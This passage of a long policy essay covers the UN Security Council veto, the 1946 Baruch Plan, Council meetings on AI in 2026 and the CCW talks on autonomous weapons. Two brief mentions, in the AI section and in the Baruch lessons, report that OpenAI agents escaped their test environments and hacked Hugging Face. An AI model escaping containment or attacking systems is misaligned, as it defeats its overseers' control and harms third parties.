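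Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so they kept a practical veto over how well the sanctions would work. The procedure also existed only because all five permanent members had agreed to it in advance. They might agree to a similar procedure for another country's programme, but probably not for their own programmes.

The Council can also order every state to pass laws. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) traces the Council's counter-terrorism machinery to resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution requires all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' assets. A treaty on terrorist financing already existed but was not yet in force, so a single Council vote bound all states to much of what governments were still deciding whether to ratify.

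Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires all states to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Lawyers often describe the two resolutions as legislation because they impose general duties with no end date instead of responding to a particular conflict. Critics object that the Council's fifteen members should not make law for all other states.

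This power would be very useful to supporters of a technology treaty. With nine votes and no veto, the Council could bind 193 states without waiting for any of them to ratify. But resolution 1540 targets terrorists and traffickers, and it doesn't change states' own arsenals or their rights under existing treaties. The permanent members could agree to it because it required little of them. An order to stop private groups from using AI to make biological weapons might pass for the same reason. A limit on how capable an AI system any country may build would restrict the United States and China far more, and either could veto it.

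A veto can block even a draft resolution that restates an existing duty. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a draft by the United States and Japan that reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which has bound Russia since 1967.

Only an amendment to the Charter could remove the veto, and each permanent member can block an amendment. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter, though none has ever met. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call one, and no permanent member can veto the decision, but the conference's proposals need the same ratifications.

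Permanent members have sometimes ratified amendments they did not vote for. In 1963, the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the amendment by 1965. The amendment did not affect their vetoes, so it is weak evidence that they would accept changes to the veto.

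### Attempts to limit the veto

Because the Charter is so difficult to amend, other states have tried to work around the veto or make it embarrassing to use. The most ambitious attempt was the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in November 1950 at the urging of the United States. It provides that if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. Any nine Council members can call the session, and no permanent member can veto that decision because it is procedural.

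The procedure had a real effect in 1956, when the United Kingdom and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis and the Assembly then called for a ceasefire and created a UN force to supervise it. In February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly on Ukraine even though Russia voted against it. The Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion, but the war went on. The Assembly could likewise recommend an embargo against a state that broke a technology treaty, but each government would decide for itself whether to take part.

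In April 2022, the Assembly agreed without a vote to a proposal led by Liechtenstein to debate every veto within ten working days. The first debate took place that June, after China and Russia had vetoed further sanctions on North Korea, and both defended their votes. The rule has made vetoes more public, but there is little sign that it has made them rarer. In 2024, permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions, an unusually high number for the years since the Cold War.

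States have also tried to limit the use of the veto through voluntary pledges. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The same year, a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than a hundred states support each initiative. France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

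From 1946 to the end of 2025, the Soviet Union and Russia together cast more than 120 vetoes, the United States more than 80, the United Kingdom about 30, and France and China roughly 20 or fewer each. These totals understate the veto's influence, because governments often drop a draft that they expect a permanent member to block. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto in 1989, so the pledges not to use the veto in cases of atrocities restrain two states that had already stopped using it. A permanent member could also keep such a pledge while vetoing every measure against a state that broke an arms treaty.

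### The Council and AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. On 23 September 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months before the meeting, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

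Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out what the invited speakers wanted:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for the licensing of the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
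- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what advanced systems can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.

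Governments could do most of this without the Council, through a treaty or an informal arrangement. Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons comes closest to something the Council might order, since resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons by any means. Verification would need US and Chinese cooperation whether governments negotiated it in the Council or elsewhere.

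The United States rejected international control of any kind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He had told the Council much the same a year earlier (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States was more open to dealing directly with China, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents.

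China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also criticised exclusive "small circles" of countries in technology. Requiring broad consensus would probably let China block terms it disliked.

Russia objected to the forum. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности — Постпредство РФ* (2026) quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, who argued that Western states dominate the Council and that specialised bodies should handle AI. He wanted talks between governments to proceed by consensus, which would give Russia a veto there too. But Russia does not insist on consensus everywhere. In November, it won a General Assembly committee vote on its own AI resolution by 79 to 57,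 with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

No member appears to have formally proposed a binding measure on AI. Published accounts of the September meeting mention no draft resolution. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions none either. It reports António Guterres's speech at a Council debate on 24 November, in which the Secretary-General called for a multilateral framework on AI risk with independent oversight. Even non-binding statements have attracted limited support. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* records that only four Council members issued a joint statement on AI at the end of 2025, and that France was the only permanent member among them.

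*Aware but Unwired*, a report published by the Center on International Cooperation two weeks before the September meeting, concluded that a new Council body or agenda item on AI would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have. For an agenda item, this is a political judgement, since the law requires only nine votes and permanent members cannot veto the decision. The Council added Myanmar to its agenda in 2006 although China and Russia voted against it. The report recommends working with what the Council already has, including regular briefings on AI and a clearer view of when AI could count as a threat to the peace under Article 39.

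## The Baruch Plan: a proposed exception to the veto for atomic energy

In June 1946, five months after the Security Council first met, the United States proposed an exception to the veto, limited to punishing states that broke a treaty on atomic energy. The idea came from Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the talks and refused to drop it. The talks failed. The dispute over the veto, which the two sides argued about publicly, may have contributed, but they also disagreed about inspection, who should run atomic plants and when the United States should give up its bombs.

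The talks took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had set up in January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. The Commission could only make recommendations, and on security matters it answered to the Council. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) traces this arrangement to a bargain struck in Moscow in December 1945, in which the Soviet Union and the United States each accepted the other's demand. The Soviet Union wanted the Commission closely tied to the Council, where it had a veto. The United States wanted control to be introduced in stages, so that it would not have to share weapons information before safeguards existed.

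### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American plan began as a technical report that came out in March 1946. It was written by consultants advising a committee on atomic policy, which was chaired by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company, led the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

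The consultants started from the fact that mining uranium, refining it and running a reactor are much the same work whether the aim is electricity or a bomb. If states did this work themselves and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material through every step and guess what each government intended. The consultants doubted that any inspectorate could manage this. It would need a great many highly trained people, whose presence would cause friction, and countries that suspected one another would be tempted to start secret programmes.

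They therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run every plant that could make material for bombs. States could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. A government caught running its own uranium mine would then be in breach, and nobody would have to judge what it meant to do with the ore. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory.

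The consultants' plan did not include punishments for violations. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told them that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and they expected a serious violation to lead to war in any case. They estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a real threat, during which other states could attack the plant with conventional weapons. Lilienthal accepted that the plan would only provide warning, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was impossible.

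### What Baruch added

Baruch thought a warning was not enough and wanted the treaty to guarantee punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as politically unworkable at the time, but President Truman approved it. Baruch also softened the rule on mines, partly under pressure from mining companies, so that the authority would have "dominion" over raw materials without necessarily owning the mines.

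He presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. The text of his speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
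- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Baruch then told the Commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

His main argument was that a country that seized a working plant would leave too little time for extended discussion of what to do. It might need only 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years.

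This is a weak argument against the veto in particular. The Council can act within days unless a permanent member objects, in which case more time does not help. Baruch also conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, so the danger would come somewhat later than his estimate suggests. A better reason for removing the veto is that the treaty's penalties would otherwise never apply to a permanent member or to a country it chose to protect.

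In a memorandum that July, the US delegation argued that the exception would leave the UN Charter's principle of unanimity intact, because states would accept the exception freely by joining the treaty. Baruch added in October that every treaty reduces a state's sovereignty a little, and that the freedom to accept such limits is part of being sovereign.

This is right, since a state can promise in a treaty not to use a power it has. But the promise would not have amended Article 27, the Charter's voting rule, so a permanent member that broke the promise would probably still have cast a valid veto. The Soviet Union was also free to refuse the treaty.

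In the same memorandum, the delegation suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack. Article 51 of the Charter lets states defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Council, so states could then have responded to many violations without a vote. This would have made the exception to the veto much less necessary.

The exception was a reversal for the United States, which had insisted on the veto at San Francisco a year earlier. *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, a 1948 commentary by the sociologist Edward Shils, suggested that Baruch wanted a large Soviet concession in return for the American surrender of the bomb, so that the Senate would be more likely to approve the treaty. Shils also thought that Baruch wanted to add something of his own to a plan that other people had mostly written.

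It is doubtful that the Senate would have accepted the exception. In 1948, its Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose removing the veto from enforcement, because they did not want their troops sent into action without their consent.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate replied with a proposal to ban atomic weapons, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). States would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass their own laws to punish violators, while a committee studied how to ensure compliance. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone had agreed on how to inspect the others.

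According to Wu, Gromyko directly answered only one part of Baruch's plan, the exception to the veto. The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) quoted him as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". In July, he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from the 1925 protocol against using gas and bacteria in war. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, the Dutch delegate objected that thirty countries had signed the protocol, yet all the major states had kept researching these weapons. Soviet delegates often cited the same protocol as a success because the ban on gas had supposedly held during the Second World War. Both observations could be true, but the Soviet one did little to reassure a country that would have to destroy its bombs while others continued their research.

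### Daily management and punishment

During the autumn of 1946, the Soviet Union gave up its claim to a veto over the inspectors' daily work but kept its claim to a veto over the punishment of violators.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a 2020 Wilson Center commentary by the historian David Holloway on cables from Stalin's papers, describes the letter that began the change. In October 1946, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. By the end of the month, Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

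Other governments feared that inspectors working within that system would be subject to its veto. TIME's *Veto?* reported that Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet delegate, at first insisted on a veto over the inspectors' day-to-day activities. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, then withdrew the demand. The permanent members would still have to agree unanimously to create the inspection bodies, but no state could then veto their routine decisions.

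Kihss reported in the New York Herald Tribune (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946) that Gromyko confirmed this on 30 December. Gromyko told the Commission that the control bodies should have their own rules, with decisions by majority "in appropriate cases", and he repeated the phrase in a list of amendments in February 1947. But he maintained that exempting punishment from the veto would contradict the Charter.

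A veto over daily management would have ruined the American design, because a government that was violating the treaty could have stopped inspectors from finding out. A veto over punishment would have done less damage, because inspectors could still have warned other countries of a violation, and the veto would have blocked only a joint UN response.

General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, doubted that removing the veto over punishment would achieve much against a great power. He told the Commission that using force against such a power meant war, whether it opposed this by veto or by resistance. Shils agreed, and added that states threatened by a violation would defend themselves whatever the Council did. Removing the veto would not have made punishment automatic either, because the Council would still have needed seven of its eleven votes, and a violator could have bargained with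 its members or threatened them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also think the veto was probably worthless strategically, since the only real sanction was the threat of war.

This argument is convincing when the violator is a great power, but less so when it is a small country protected by a permanent member. Sanctions might stop such a country without a major war, but the later vetoes over Syria and North Korea show how much a protector can obstruct. In 1946, however, the United States and the Soviet Union were mainly worried about each other.

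### From the vote to the end of the talks

In December 1946, Baruch pressed the Commission to adopt a report by the end of the year. He tried to narrow the exception to offences that the treaty defined in advance, leaving unforeseen ones to the Council, where the veto would still apply. Several delegates who supported him would still have preferred a compromise. The Chinese delegate said he would vote for Baruch's resolutions but that a unanimous decision might be desirable, and the British delegate said he had hoped for wording that everyone could accept.

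The Commission voted on 30 December. The Netherlands suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how far the members agreed on the rest, but did not insist. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No member had a veto in the Commission, and its report was only a recommendation, so it is misleading for Zaidi and Dafoe to call the abstentions an effective veto. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

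The Security Council took up the report in February 1947. According to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that the plan was meant to secure a monopoly for one country. He also said that eight months had been lost because the United States would not agree to a ban until a full control system was ready. In March, the Council sent the question back to the Commission.

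The Soviet Union presented more detailed proposals of its own in June 1947. The main differences that remained were these:

| Question | Majority's plan | Soviet position in 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | One treaty for control and disarmament, with bombs going at a later stage | A treaty banning atomic weapons first |
| Dangerous plants | The international agency runs them | States run them |
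| Inspection | Wide access, including searches for secret plants | Periodic visits to declared plants, and special investigations on suspicion |
| Daily decisions of the control body | No veto | Majority vote "in appropriate cases" |
| Punishment | No veto to protect a violator | The Security Council decides, with the veto |

The Commission adopted a second report that September by ten votes to one, with Poland abstaining and the Soviet Union now voting against. The Council never considered it. In May 1948, the Commission admitted in a third report that the talks had reached an impasse.

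In June 1948, the Soviet Union formally vetoed a Council resolution to approve all three reports. The United States and its supporters then turned to the General Assembly, which approved the plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the approval was not binding. During that session, the Soviet Union offered to let the ban and the control system take effect at the same time, but it still rejected international management. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly suspended the Commission's work.

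### Whether the veto killed the plan

The evidence that the dispute over the veto hurt the plan comes mostly from what people said at the time. Gromyko objected to the exception in his first speech and again on the day of the vote. Kihss, who reported on that vote, described the veto over punishment as the members' only major disagreement. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official, worked on the early arms control talks and later wrote a history of them. According to Wu, he thought the exception made the Soviet Union suspect an attack on the basis of the whole postwar settlement, under which the great powers were supposed to act together.

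But Kihss overstated how much the members agreed. In February 1947, Gromyko's amendments seemed to accept international management of atomic plants, and for about two weeks a compromise looked possible. On 5 March, apparently after new instructions from Moscow, he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". It was the core of the Acheson-Lilienthal design, which predated Baruch's first mention of the veto.

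Soviet resistance to inspection was nearly as serious. Under the June 1947 proposals, inspectors would normally visit only the plants a government had declared, and could investigate further if they had grounds for suspicion. Shils objected that inspectors who saw only declared plants would seldom find such grounds. They also could not rely on a plant's accounts to reveal a theft, because nobody could measure precisely how much material was lost in normal processing. Dropping the exception to the veto would not have solved either problem.

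The order of the steps was probably even harder to agree on. The United States had sent most of its army home after the war and was relying on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet forces. In July 1946, Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. The majority in the Commission said only that the bombs should be given up once the safeguards gave security to all, and it never set a date.

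The majority also wanted the Commission to decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union could expect to lose those votes by about ten to two, so it would have had to open its territory first and then trust its opponents to decide when the Americans should disarm. Shils blamed the United States for never working out a timetable that might have reassured both sides.

There is also good reason to doubt that Stalin wanted an agreement. Holloway points out that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. It made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering a respectable alternative. Holloway concludes that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin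 would not have given up making his own bomb.

The cables themselves are less conclusive. They show Stalin and Molotov adjusting the wording of resolutions, and the case that the two men did not want a deal depends on the bomb programme and on Gromyko's late recollection. Still, Shils seems to have been wrong that the Soviet leaders obstructed the talks because they did not understand how important the bomb was, since they had just launched a crash programme to build one.

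American motives were not much better, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. They find that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many sufficient causes that removing one would probably not have prevented it.

This fits Bechhoefer's other conclusion, that the exception to the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Defending the equality of the great powers under the Charter was much easier than explaining why foreign inspectors should not look for secret bomb factories. Bechhoefer thought the United States should have asked what Gromyko meant by "appropriate cases", which would have moved the argument from the veto to the powers of the control body. Wu blames Baruch for missing this chance in 1947, but Baruch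 had resigned by then. He had an earlier chance when Gromyko used the phrase in front of him on the day of the vote.

So the dispute over the veto probably did not cause the plan to fail, though it made it easier for Moscow to refuse and used up time and goodwill. Shils thought the United States should have given way on the veto even if the Soviet Union was likely to refuse anyway, because the concession would have sacrificed little and shown whether a deal was possible.

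The Soviet Union's practical veto mattered more than its formal one. The ten states that voted for the plan could have signed a treaty among themselves, but it would have had little point, because the United States would not give up its bombs while the Soviet Union remained free to build some. Baruch's exception would have applied only after the Soviet Union had joined, so it could not help get the Soviet Union to join.

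### What the case suggests about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about controlling later technologies, including AI. They find it encouraging that the American government officially proposed that an international body run a whole industry, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. They think such proposals can gain support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. But the support may not last, and it comes from people with very different motives. Some of the scientists behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report hoped to change how nations dealt with each other, while other supporters wanted above all to protect American power.

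Baruch's plan also contained what has been called a "hidden U.S. veto." One of the first steps was a survey of uranium and thorium, which would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up very little. If the United States had then disliked how things were going, it could have stopped with little loss. This power came from the order of the steps and from U.S. possession of the bombs, not from any clause in the plan. A treaty on AI that asked the leading country to give up its advantage last would have the same feature, and its rivals would probably notice.

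Some present-day campaigners for an AI treaty use Baruch's name, but Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about the comparison and list many differences themselves:

- Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI.
- AI is already valuable throughout the economy, so limits on it would cost more.
- Nuclear tests and the supply of nuclear material are easier to monitor than AI development.
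- A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from still more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more advanced AI stops being useful.
- Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the dangers of AI can seem theoretical or fantastic.

They also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. The last difference on the list has probably shrunk since they wrote in 2021, because OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, though their escape was not comparable to the destruction of a city.

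One difference could make an agreement on AI easier. In 1946, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and under each side's proposal, the other would have had to take the first large risk. The United States and China both have advanced AI, so they could in principle accept the same limit on the same day. Each would still have to let the other verify compliance, which Zaidi and Dafoe expect to be harder for AI than it was for uranium.

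## Consensus rules and the talks on autonomous weapons

All 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have a veto, whereas no state had one in the UN commission that considered Baruch's plan. The CCW veto covers much more than the final text. A party can block a meeting's agenda, block an expert group's mandate, or refuse a draft until the others remove the sentences it dislikes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, and Russia, sometimes with the United States, has used its veto in each of these ways.

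### How the CCW decides

The CCW is a framework convention, a general treaty whose specific duties are in separate protocols. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has five protocols, including one on mines and booby traps and one that bans blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

Only twenty parties need to accept a protocol for it to enter into force, but the parties adopt its text by consensus, so one objection can stop it. The most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left after a war. The last new protocol to ban a weapon was the one on lasers, in 1995.

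Procedural decisions also need consensus. Every meeting opens by adopting an agenda, confirming the rules of procedure and organising its work. These steps are usually formalities, but a state can withhold its agreement until the others give it something it wants. In many other forums, a majority could settle the matter by a vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

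Russia has used this power several times:

- In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, it complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and blocked basic procedural decisions for two days. The Brazilian chair then moved the meeting into an informal format, which ended the live broadcast. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the broadcast to continue, and the chair agreed, but Russia blocked that as well.
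- In November 2023, it objected to the participation of observers, who include UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups. It wanted them to speak only in informal sessions, according to Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*.
- In November 2024, it agreed to confirm the rules only if each non-governmental observer spoke once, informally, after states had finished their own discussion. The whole annual meeting took place in informal mode, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) records.

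The next annual meeting avoided a dispute by doing very little. Its president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, told delegates that his nomination had depended on a shortened format. They skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

An informal meeting is a sensible response to a blocked agenda because it lets diplomats keep talking. But it has no official status and leaves no public record, which suits a state that wants to avoid a decision and public scrutiny.

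### From the first talks to the September 2026 report

Autonomous weapons first came up in the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. The subject moved to the CCW the next year because it concerned disarmament, and in 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts to study it. The group's 2023 mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore set out what a treaty might contain, but the parties had not agreed that there would be one.

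By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group still had to adopt the draft, and at its last session, in early September, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting it in a closed meeting. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Washington Post, lists some of what they removed:

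- requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable"
- a duty on users to take ethical considerations into account
- a requirement that a human verify targets identified by AI before a strike

Each of the two countries had a team of about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned earlier in the year against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The negotiating group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026).

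This is close to what Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme predicts. The states that wanted stronger wording could have rejected the report, but the group's mandate was about to expire, so they would have gone to the November conference without an agreed text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the same opponents have no veto there.

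| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution mainly requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to every UN member |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW group's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

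The 2023 result is from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, and the next two are from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly votes again on texts that the committee approves. In December 2025 it adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

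In the committee vote on 29 October 2026, the five states against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, so its opposition is fairly recent and a later government might reverse it.

The vote put some pressure on the CCW but could not direct it, because the CCW's parties make their own decisions. Support for a treaty was also lower than the vote count, because an "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and a government that wanted only guidelines could vote in favour.

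Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Some of the 130 may not belong to the CCW. Midway through the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were CCW parties and voted for a mandate, they would make up 77 per cent of the 128 parties, well over two thirds. But some states open to negotiating might abstain in a vote, particularly if the United States were pressing them to.

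### The dispute over the agenda

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposed timetables for talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The United States suggested taking five years to settle a mandate, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting.

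The first problem was the agenda, rather than any of these proposals. Russia blocked it on Monday, as it had done the week before at two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, and both of those meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Russia complained mainly about the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine.

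At the smaller meetings, Russia had demanded that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". The whole segment would have to stop if any party reported a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Russia was in effect using its veto over the agenda to seek a veto for every party over the observers. Although the United States shared Russia's dislike of a binding treaty, it objected to the conditions, as did Panama and the United Kingdom.

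The conference did take up autonomous weapons, but much of the bargaining took place in private, and states outside the CCW had little access to those talks. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which has signed the CCW but never ratified it, shouted at the chair about the exclusion of non-members.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Schialer's proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline. The fullest account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for such treaties, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the wording of each draft:

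| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with the main parts in square brackets (the mark for wording not yet agreed); "consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
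| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5:00. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

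According to reports, Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Other delegates suspected a two-level game, in which a negotiator claims that superiors at home have ruled out a concession so that others will have to concede instead.

The majority gave up the word "protocol" on Friday night, several hours before it gave up "negotiate", and the first concession may have mattered more. A mandate to "elaborate" can produce a binding treaty. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty in 2024. But the 2019 resolution specified a convention, whereas the CCW mandate specifies only an instrument.

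The majority made all the important concessions. Its members also had vetoes and could have refused the weak mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to refuse any mandate that left the outcome open. But without agreement there would have been no mandate, a result Russia could accept much more easily than the majority could.

### A step forward or a failure

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026),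 tired negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

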